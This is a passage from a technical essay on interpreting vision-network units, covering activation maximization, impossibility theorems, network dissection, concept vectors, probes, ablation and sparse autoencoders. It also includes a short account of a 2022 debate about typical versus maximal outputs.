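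The position of the wings also matters. The test compares activations position by position, and Inception-V1's largest layer has 802,816 activations. Photographers usually put the airliner in the middle of the picture, whereas optimization often scatters its parts across the image, and a wing in the corner activates different neurons from a wing in the center. Position matters less in later layers because their grids are coarser, which could explain some of the rise in similarity. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the rise is due to position.

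These objections make the result less decisive, but they don't show that the visualizations are reliable. Someone who claims that an optimized image shows how the network recognizes airliners still has to explain why, through most of the network, the image produces activations no more similar to those from airliner photographs than a cat photograph does.

A high score would not settle the question either. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. An optimized image of realistic cows in a meadow could pass the test and still lead people to call the unit a cow detector. Dataset examples always pass because they are photographs, but viewers can misread them in the same way.

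### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Suppose the optimization worked perfectly and found the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible activations, along with the values of those activations. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about the unit, nobody can be sure of predicting its responses to other images from this information.

The trivial strategy of always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activations limits the error to half the range. The theorem is that no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and the same two activations, for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem is that no method can guarantee even a correct answer to whether an image's activation is closer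 to the highest or the lowest value.

The proof uses functions of a single number. Let $x$ be the completeness of a wing, from 0 for no wing to 1 for a whole one, and consider two units:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1) \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

| Completeness of the wing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

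Both units have their highest activation for a whole wing and their lowest for no wing. For half a wing, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. Someone who guesses an activation of $g$ for half a wing is wrong by $g$ about the first unit and by $1-g$ about the second. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little.

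| What someone knows about the unit | Do the two extremes guarantee a better prediction? |
|---|---|
| It is part of a neural network | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise, or never rises | No |
| Its graph is made of straight pieces | No |
| It is convex, so its graph never bulges upwards | Still no, but the worst error might shrink to a quarter of the range |
| It can change only at a known, limited rate | Only which extreme is closer, and only if the rate is low enough |
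| It is a straight line in one variable | Yes, exactly |

Even linear units with two inputs can share the images that activate them most and least, yet respond differently to other pictures. Let $x_1$ be the amount of wing in a picture and $x_2$ the amount of cloud, both between 0 and 1. One unit computes $x_1$ and another computes $1 - x_2$, so the first responds to wings and the second to the absence of clouds. A cloudless picture of a wing gives both their highest activation, and a picture of clouds without a wing gives both their lowest. But a picture of a wing among clouds gives the first unit an activation of 1 and the second an activation of 0.

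In practice, researchers could tell these two units apart by using a regularizer. A penalty on squared pixel values makes a linear unit's optimized image a scaled copy of its weights, so a wing would appear only in the first unit's image. *Don't trust your eyes* acknowledges that regularization could make linear units predictable in this way. The theorem concerns only the extremes, and researchers often have more information.

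### Real networks and worst cases

Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, so the theorem's counterexamples might rarely arise in an ImageNet classifier, which learns from photographs. The proof does cover networks trained to fit their data as well as possible, but whoever builds the counterexample can also choose the data. *Don't trust your eyes* leaves open how often such cases occur, but points out that the counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily learn.

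Training on photographs doesn't rule out either of the two wing units, for example, whether the one that ignores half a wing or the one that responds fully to it. But a researcher who confused them would still be right that both detect wings. The theorem is about predicting a unit's exact activations or which half of the range they fall in, and a unit's name can be correct without allowing either prediction.

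The same reasoning applies to dataset examples, since two units could share their ten most activating photographs and differ on nearly everything else. Yet people who saw such photographs predicted activations well in Borowski's experiments. People may therefore predict well despite the lack of a guarantee, but they can't know from the images alone whether they will be right about a particular unit.

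Some preliminary evidence indicates that simpler units are easier for people to interpret, as the theory suggests. For 84 units of Inception-V1, the researchers started the optimization from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply its path turned between steps. In earlier prediction tests, people had scored better on units whose paths turned less in the first steps (the correlation between turning and score was −0.36). The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and the path's distance from a straight line showed no relationship to people's scores.

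Someone can also alter a network so that its visualizations are misleading, with almost no change in its accuracy. For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

### Images that stay closer to photographs

Geirhos and his co-authors suggest that anyone who proposes a new visualization method should run their test on it. *Feature Accentuation* ran the test on accentuation, a method that starts from a photograph and stays close to it. It measured similarity with Pearson correlation. Ordinary visualizations again took different paths from photographs, but accentuated images for a class took paths similar to those of its photographs. On average, these "supernatural images", as the researchers call them, were even more similar to the photographs than the photographs were to one another.

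Some of this similarity is expected, because the method penalizes differences from the source photograph in one of the network's layers. If that photograph already belongs to the class, the result starts out with the right kind of activations. But similarity to an ordinary photograph can't explain why the images did better than ordinary photographs.

A simple model suggests how this could happen. Suppose that each photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the whole class and an unrelated part of its own, with equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but the common part has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each photograph. Accentuating an airliner image could strengthen the common part, so that the result resembles each airliner photograph more than the photographs resemble one another. If so, accentuation would do what people hope visualization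 does, at least for class outputs.

The supernatural images came from penalties of intermediate strength. Without a penalty, the results took paths more like those of ordinary visualizations.

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, optimizes an image so that its activations match those of photographs, instead of maximizing one unit's activation. For each channel, it sorts the image's activations and the photographs' activations separately, then compares the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. This objective penalizes repeated wings because they would produce more high activations in a channel than photographs do.

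However, sorting discards position. Ten active positions scattered across a picture fit the distribution as well as ten adjacent ones, so an image can have the correct distribution without the wings being attached to the airplane. The researchers acknowledge that VITAL, like the other methods they tried, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

VITAL and accentuation show that optimizing pixels doesn't have to produce the mismatch with photographs. But a similarity test is weaker evidence for a method designed to increase similarity. A realistic picture of an airliner can produce activations much like a photograph's because the method made it resemble photographs, regardless of what the unit responds to.

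### Typical and maximal instances

A typical wing is like most wings people see. A maximal wing is whatever scores highest on some measure of how wing-like things are, and it can look quite different from a typical one. A 2022 dispute about computer-generated faces depended on this distinction.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed what she saw as gaps in the argument that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic for humanity. Part of that argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. An AI with all our values except a dislike of boredom, for example, might prefer a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn from photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. She showed eight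 generated faces that she had not specially selected, though she said she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She thought forgetting the nose was the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing from memory.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He granted that an AI can work out what a face is, but argued that if someone asks it for the most facelike thing possible, the result won't look very human.

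Critics answered that a face generator learns how faces vary in photographs and then draws samples, so it produces typical faces rather than searching for a maximum. One critic set a generator's random inputs to their most probable values and got an ordinary face.

Others defended Soares by saying that the generator was the wrong thing to examine. An AI that pursues a goal searches for whatever scores highest, so the scoring has to stay reliable under that search. For example, someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one. They predicted that maximizing a face detector's score would give something like DeepDream's pictures, or worse. The critics replied that a program can combine the score with a model of realistic images instead of maximizing the score alone. A defender objected that this sacrifices some of the score for typicality, which is a real drawback if the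 best outcome is unlike anything in the training examples.

Grace's faces are good evidence that a network can learn what typical faces look like, including their noses, but they don't show what happens when someone searches for the maximum, as activation maximization does.

A classifier can be excellent on typical instances and still have a bizarre maximum. Suppose that the only relevant property of a shape is its ratio of length to width, $x$. In an invented collection, wings have an average ratio of 9, other airplane parts have an average of 3, and both vary normally with a standard deviation of 2. If the two groups are equally common, the correct log odds that a shape is a wing are

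$$\log \frac{P(\text{wing} \mid x)}{P(\text{other} \mid x)} = \frac{(x-3)^2 - (x-9)^2}{2 \times 2^2} = 1.5\,(x - 6)$$

A unit that outputs this number classifies about 93% of the shapes correctly, and no other rule does better. Its activation is 4.5 for a typical wing but keeps rising as the shape gets longer, reaching 141 at a ratio of 100. Without a regularizer, activation maximization would therefore produce a needle-like shape, even though no wing in the collection resembles one. The unit has learned that wings are longer than other parts, but its training didn't require it to learn that a shape can be too long to be a wing.

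Combining the activation with a model of photographs moves the result back towards typical wings. If we multiply each shape's natural probability by $e^{\beta a(x)}$, the sampled wings have an average ratio of $9 + 6\beta$. They are typical when $\beta = 0$, noticeably stretched when $\beta = 0.5$ (an average ratio of 12), and much closer to needles when $\beta$ is large.

A strange optimized image is weak evidence that a unit lacks a concept. The needle-drawing unit does well on Freiesleben's coactivation condition. People might also fail a test based on maximal images, even though they know what a face is. Nobody knows what picture would most strongly activate the parts of the human brain that detect faces. One participant in the dispute expected it to look monstrous, while another pointed out that cartoon faces have exaggerated features and look fine.

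An activation maximization image that looks ordinary is also limited evidence. If the image for a supposed wing unit shows a well-proportioned wing, the unit's activation peaks there, at least among the images the regularizer allows. The image doesn't show how quickly the activation falls for shorter wings, or whether a tail fin still activates the unit strongly. Finding that out requires measuring the unit's activation on photographs of short wings and tail fins.

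## Tests that could show a unit represents wings

Network dissection makes measurements of this kind for every unit in a layer at once. It tests coactivation, the first of Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept. Testing the second, functional role, requires changing the network and checking what it can no longer do.

### Matching units to labeled photographs

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts. For objects, parts and materials, the labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept. For each unit, the method

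1. records the unit's activation at every position in every image;
2. finds the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed;
3. marks the area $M$ of each image where the activation is above the threshold;
4. compares $M$ with the area $L$ that carries the label for a concept, such as "airplane".

The overlap score, called intersection over union, adds up these areas over the whole collection:

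$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

Freiesleben's criticisms of these numbers are mostly right. The threshold is 0.04, as he says, but he is wrong that it comes without any explanation. Bau and his co-authors say that a different threshold would change the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. That is a good reason to use the threshold to compare networks, but not to call a particular unit an airplane detector.

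His figure of about 30% for the best examples is also roughly right. On Bau, Zhou and colleagues' project page for the method, the highest score among the sample units is 0.293, for trains, and the best airplane unit scores 0.172.

The count of 37 airplane units is plausible, although the text of *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* gives no separate count for airplanes. In that paper, Zhou, Bau and Torralba report that "airplane" was the most common label in a ResNet trained to classify scenes, where 774 units shared 84 object labels, about nine units per label. Those 774 units are about 38% of the 2,048 in their layer, so Freiesleben exaggerates when he says that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the threshold.

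A low score can also understate how selective a unit is. Suppose airplanes cover 2% of the total area of the photographs. The unit always marks 0.5% of that area, so even a unit that marks only airplanes scores just $0.5/2 = 0.25$.

| Overlap score | Share of the marked area that is on airplanes |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | 2%, as expected by chance |
| 0.04 | 19% |
| 0.17 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 100% |

In this example, a unit that barely passes the threshold coincides with airplanes about ten times as often as it would by chance, but four fifths of its strongest activations are on something else. Freiesleben is therefore right that a score of 0.04 is too low to justify naming a unit, but the best airplane units are considerably better than their scores suggest.

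In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested unit 150 of their scene classifier, the airplane detector that Räz questions. Its overlap score was only 0.09. They then ran it on photographs from ImageNet, which the network had not trained on, and checked whether its highest activation in each photograph was above a fixed value. This rule distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, weighting planes and other objects equally.

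However, airplanes are rare in ImageNet, where they make up two of the 1,000 classes. If the rule is right 85.6% of the time for both groups, only about 1.2% of the photographs above the threshold show airplanes:

$$\frac{0.002 \times 0.856}{0.002 \times 0.856 + 0.998 \times 0.144} \approx 0.012$$

Unit 150 therefore does poorly at staying quiet when there is no airplane, which coactivation also requires.

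A unit with a good overlap score for a concept may also be responding to something else. Unit 759 in a layer of GoogLeNet was labeled "airplane" with a score of 0.144, but Bau and his co-authors describe it as activating on "white ellipsoids and jets", which is close to the shiny tube Räz had in mind. The label can even depend on the activation threshold. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) examined one unit that responded to paintings and another to horses. When weaker activations were counted too, the best label for both was the color brown.

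In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced the units of one layer with random mixtures of them, which preserved all the information in the layer. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. So single units are better places to look for concepts than random directions, though a carefully chosen direction might be better.

### Concept activation vectors

Network dissection can't find a concept that a network represents only through a combination of units. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that can. A researcher collects photographs of a concept, such as stripes, and some random photographs, then records all the activations in one layer for each photograph. A simple classifier, called a probe, learns to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector $v$ is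 the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the concept's side.

The next step is to find out whether the concept matters for a class, such as "zebra". Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for a photograph $x$, and let $h$ be the function that turns them into the class score. The sensitivity

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move towards the concept. The final result is the share of the class's photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

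Even a random set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe against different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its results differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test ruled out the concept "dotted", which had seemed important for zebras.

They also tested the method on networks for which they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were accurate for some networks and often wrong for others. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each one had relied on the picture or the words. The concept vectors' results closely matched these findings for cabs and cucumbers.

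The method also supports the best-known result from optimized images, the dumbbells with arms attached. Using 30 photographs of each concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried did. But the method counts only whether $S(x)$ is positive, so it doesn't show how much the dumbbell score would fall without an arm.

The most useful probe for testing the wing unit is one trained to separate wings from related concepts, such as fuselages, thin bars and empty skies, instead of from random photographs. It would have to rely on something specific to wings. If most of the probe's weight fell on the supposed wing unit, that would support the label. If the weight were spread over hundreds of units, the network might well represent wings, but not in that unit.

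### Probes that miss their concept

A probe can be accurate without having learned its concept. For *Probing the Probes*, three researchers in Norway trained probes for 148 kinds of object, using activations from an ImageNet classifier. They then trained a second set of probes that never saw the object at all. For horses, the procedure was to

1. train an ordinary probe on photographs with and without horses;
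2. collect photographs without horses that the probe mistook for horses;
3. train a second probe to separate these mistakes from other photographs without horses;
4. test both probes on new photographs with and without horses.

Across the 148 objects, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. The ordinary probes had evidently learned a good deal about each object's surroundings.

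In another test, the researchers kept the objects but replaced their backgrounds with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Probes trained on outlines of the objects did better, but the best kind reached only 61%. Some of the drop may have come from the test itself, since a horse pasted into a random scene makes an odd picture that may affect the network in other ways. Still, it would be unwise to trust a wing vector trained only on pictures of wings in the sky.

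Activation maximization images did reveal the problem. The image for the ordinary "car" vector showed vegetation and pieces of road. When the researchers removed the part this vector shared with the car-free version, the vegetation and road became much less prominent. Vectors from probes trained on outlines produced images of boats with less water and horses with less grass.

The researchers found the photographs closest to each vector less useful for spotting such errors. That makes sense, because a photograph of a car usually includes a road whether or not the vector depends on the road. The finding is good evidence for the defenders' claim that optimization can separate a cause from what accompanies it. But the test was not blind, because the researchers knew which vector had produced each image.

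The images also did not reveal that many vectors for concepts such as "building" depended on the upper corners of the picture, possibly as a sign of sky. Only maps of where each vector's evidence came from showed this clearly. An optimized image full of runway would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the label "wing", but an image without runway would be weaker evidence for the label.

### Silencing units

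Coactivation tests don't show whether the network uses a unit. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) silenced units one at a time by setting their weights to zero, then measured the accuracy for each class. One unit in a scene classifier responded to beds. Silencing it lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

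A loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points, because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. Earlier researchers had looked mainly at overall accuracy and found that units selective for one class were no more important than others. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that result, but also found that removing a more selective unit tended to reduce accuracy more in the class it affected most.

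Freiesleben finds the accuracy losses from silencing units unconvincing. He puts them at about 8% per class on average, with 50% in one extreme case. The paper that measured the losses reports the extreme case, in which silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points. It gives no average of 8%, but it reports that for more than half of the units in the same layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

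Picking out the worst of 365 classes exaggerates these losses somewhat, since each class had only 200 test photographs and some will do badly by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units as a control, the worst-affected classes lost less. The losses also make sense, because a network that can't detect beds should have trouble recognizing bedrooms.

After removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks, Olah reported more specific errors, which occurred on right-facing animals. A unit for fur or snouts would presumably matter just as much for left-facing animals, so these errors fit the detector's label better than the obvious alternatives.

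### Why a small loss can mean redundancy

Silencing a unit may make little difference because other units do the same job. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives this as a reason the network it examined withstood the loss of units. In an invented example, a network labels a picture "airliner" if any of its wing units responds. Each unit misses 10% of airliners, independently of the others, and the network has no other way to recognize them.

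| Number of wing units | Accuracy on airliners | Accuracy with one unit silenced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.9 points |

The units detect wings equally well in all three rows. A researcher who silenced one of three units would see a loss of less than a point and might conclude that the unit had nothing to do with wings.

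Training can make a network more redundant. Zhou and colleagues trained one network while randomly switching off half the units in a layer at each step, a technique called dropout. Silencing any one unit in that layer then reduced accuracy on individual classes much less, because the network had learned to spread the information across units.

Silencing several units together can expose this redundancy. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class cut its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten cut it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

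Bau and colleagues (2020) measured how well a scene classifier could tell ski resorts from other places, a task where random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 units lowered the network's accuracy over all scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the 20 units most important to each of the other classes lowered it to 53.0% on average. The researchers ranked the units on the training photographs and measured the losses on others, so the ranking did not simply reflect chance.

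These experiments weaken one of Freiesleben's inferences. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. The ski resort results show that the losses from removing single units are a poor guide to the loss from removing many together. But the 20 ski resort units were the ones whose removal did the most damage, whatever they responded to. Bau and colleagues did remove 20 units that shared the label "tree" from a network that generates pictures of churches, and more than half of the tree area disappeared from its pictures. None of these studies included the equivalent test on a classifier, so Freiesleben's prediction remains untested.

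If silencing ten redundant wing units together ruins the network's recognition of airliners, the network uses wings, and the group may well represent them. But each unit alone would still largely fail Freiesleben's second condition, because removing it changes almost nothing.

### Learned directions instead of neurons

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to deal with concepts that are spread over several neurons. The autoencoder turns a layer's activations $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, most of them close to zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list. Training minimizes

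$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature and $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the feature activations. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second rewards using few features.

Suppose one neuron responds to wings and ceiling fans, and another to wings and boats. A wing gives both neurons an activation of 1. Describing this with one feature per neuron adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the second term. A single feature that points halfway between the two neurons can rebuild the same pattern with an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If wings are common enough, training therefore favors a separate wing feature, even though neither neuron responds only to wings.

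In *SALVE*, Vegard Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores in a small ResNet that distinguishes ten classes. Most classes had one dominant feature. When he ran activation maximization on the golf ball feature, starting from noise, circular shapes appeared first, then recognizable golf balls. He then edited the network to test what such features do.

To weaken a feature, he reduced the weights of the neurons that make up its direction:

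$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is neuron $j$'s share in the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches almost to zero and left its accuracy on other classes nearly unchanged. In a picture that contained both a church and a golf ball, suppressing this feature switched the network's answer from "church" to "golf ball". Strengthening the golf ball feature caused the same switch.

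Combining an image with an edit addresses Freiesleben's concern, since the image shows what activates the feature and the edit shows what the feature does. But the church and golf ball features are easy cases. They come from the layer just before the scores, and each belongs mainly to one class, so they may be little more than the class outputs.

A feature for towers is closer to the wing example because towers, like wings, are a part that several classes share. The photographs that activated it most showed churches and tall, old-fashioned petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches. Flovik attributes this to the network having other features for recognizing churches, such as stained glass and steeples. Someone who tested only churches might have concluded that the network did not use towers.

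The edit weakens everything that passes through the chosen neurons, including other features that use them. These side effects were small with ten classes but larger in a test with a hundred. Suppressing the tower feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which may mean that the network uses towers as evidence against chain saws. In a network with 1,000 classes, a researcher who suppressed a wing feature this way would need to check that a drop in accuracy on airliners didn't come from also weakening a feature for engines or sky.

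### A procedure for the wing unit

A researcher can combine these methods into one test of the supposed wing unit. Each step below can produce evidence against the label "wing", and the steps that take less work come first.

1. **State the label and its rivals.** The researcher writes down what counts as a wing, including awkward cases such as tail fins and turbine blades. The rivals are thin bars, whole airplanes, objects against blue sky, and a mixture of unrelated things. For each one, the researcher also predicts which pictures will activate the unit and which classes will suffer without it. If "wing" and a rival lead to the same predictions for every available picture, no result can favor wings over that rival until the researcher finds better pictures.

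2. **Fix the source images and regularizers.** The researcher settles these on other units and then keeps every image that reaches the required activation. The label is in trouble if wings appear only with an image model trained on photographs, or only from source images that already contained wings. It is also in trouble if erasing the wings lowers the activation no more than erasing other areas of the same size.

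3. **Have people label the images blind.** Viewers describe the images in their own words, mixed with images of other units. Writing "wing" about as often for the other units counts against the label. If they mostly write "airplane" or "blade", that rival becomes the better hypothesis.

4. **Measure the unit on controlled pictures.** Photographs and computer renderings should show wings without airplanes, airplanes without wings, and both against several backgrounds. The researcher might require in advance that a random picture with a wing activates the unit more than a random picture without one at least 90% of the time. Missing that target counts against wings, as does a strong response to railings or to fuselages without wings. The pictures should include moderate activations as well as extreme ones, since the best label can change between the two.

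5. **Silence the unit.** The network should get worse at a task where wings help, such as telling airliners from airships, and the loss should be larger than when the researcher silences other units with similar average activations. If it isn't, either the network doesn't use the unit for this task or other units can replace it.

The last step needs a comparison between pictures with and without wings, because silencing a unit for fuselages or sky could also make airliners harder to recognize. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

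| Pictures of airliners | Accuracy before | Accuracy after silencing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings visible | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| Wings covered | 70% | 68% | 2 points |

The unit contributes 12 points more when wings are visible, as we would expect if it represents wings. If both losses were 14 points, the unit would be contributing something that remains when the wings are covered, and "wing" would be the wrong label for its role.

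If neither loss is noticeable, the researcher should silence a group of units before rejecting the label. The group could be the units that responded most like this one in step 4, or a direction found by a probe trained to separate wings from their rivals. The researcher should choose the group using one set of pictures and measure the loss on another. A large loss that depends on wings being visible would mean the network uses information about wings but doesn't depend on this particular unit. If silencing the group does no more damage than silencing the same number of random units, the label fails on functional role, however reliably the unit responds to wings.
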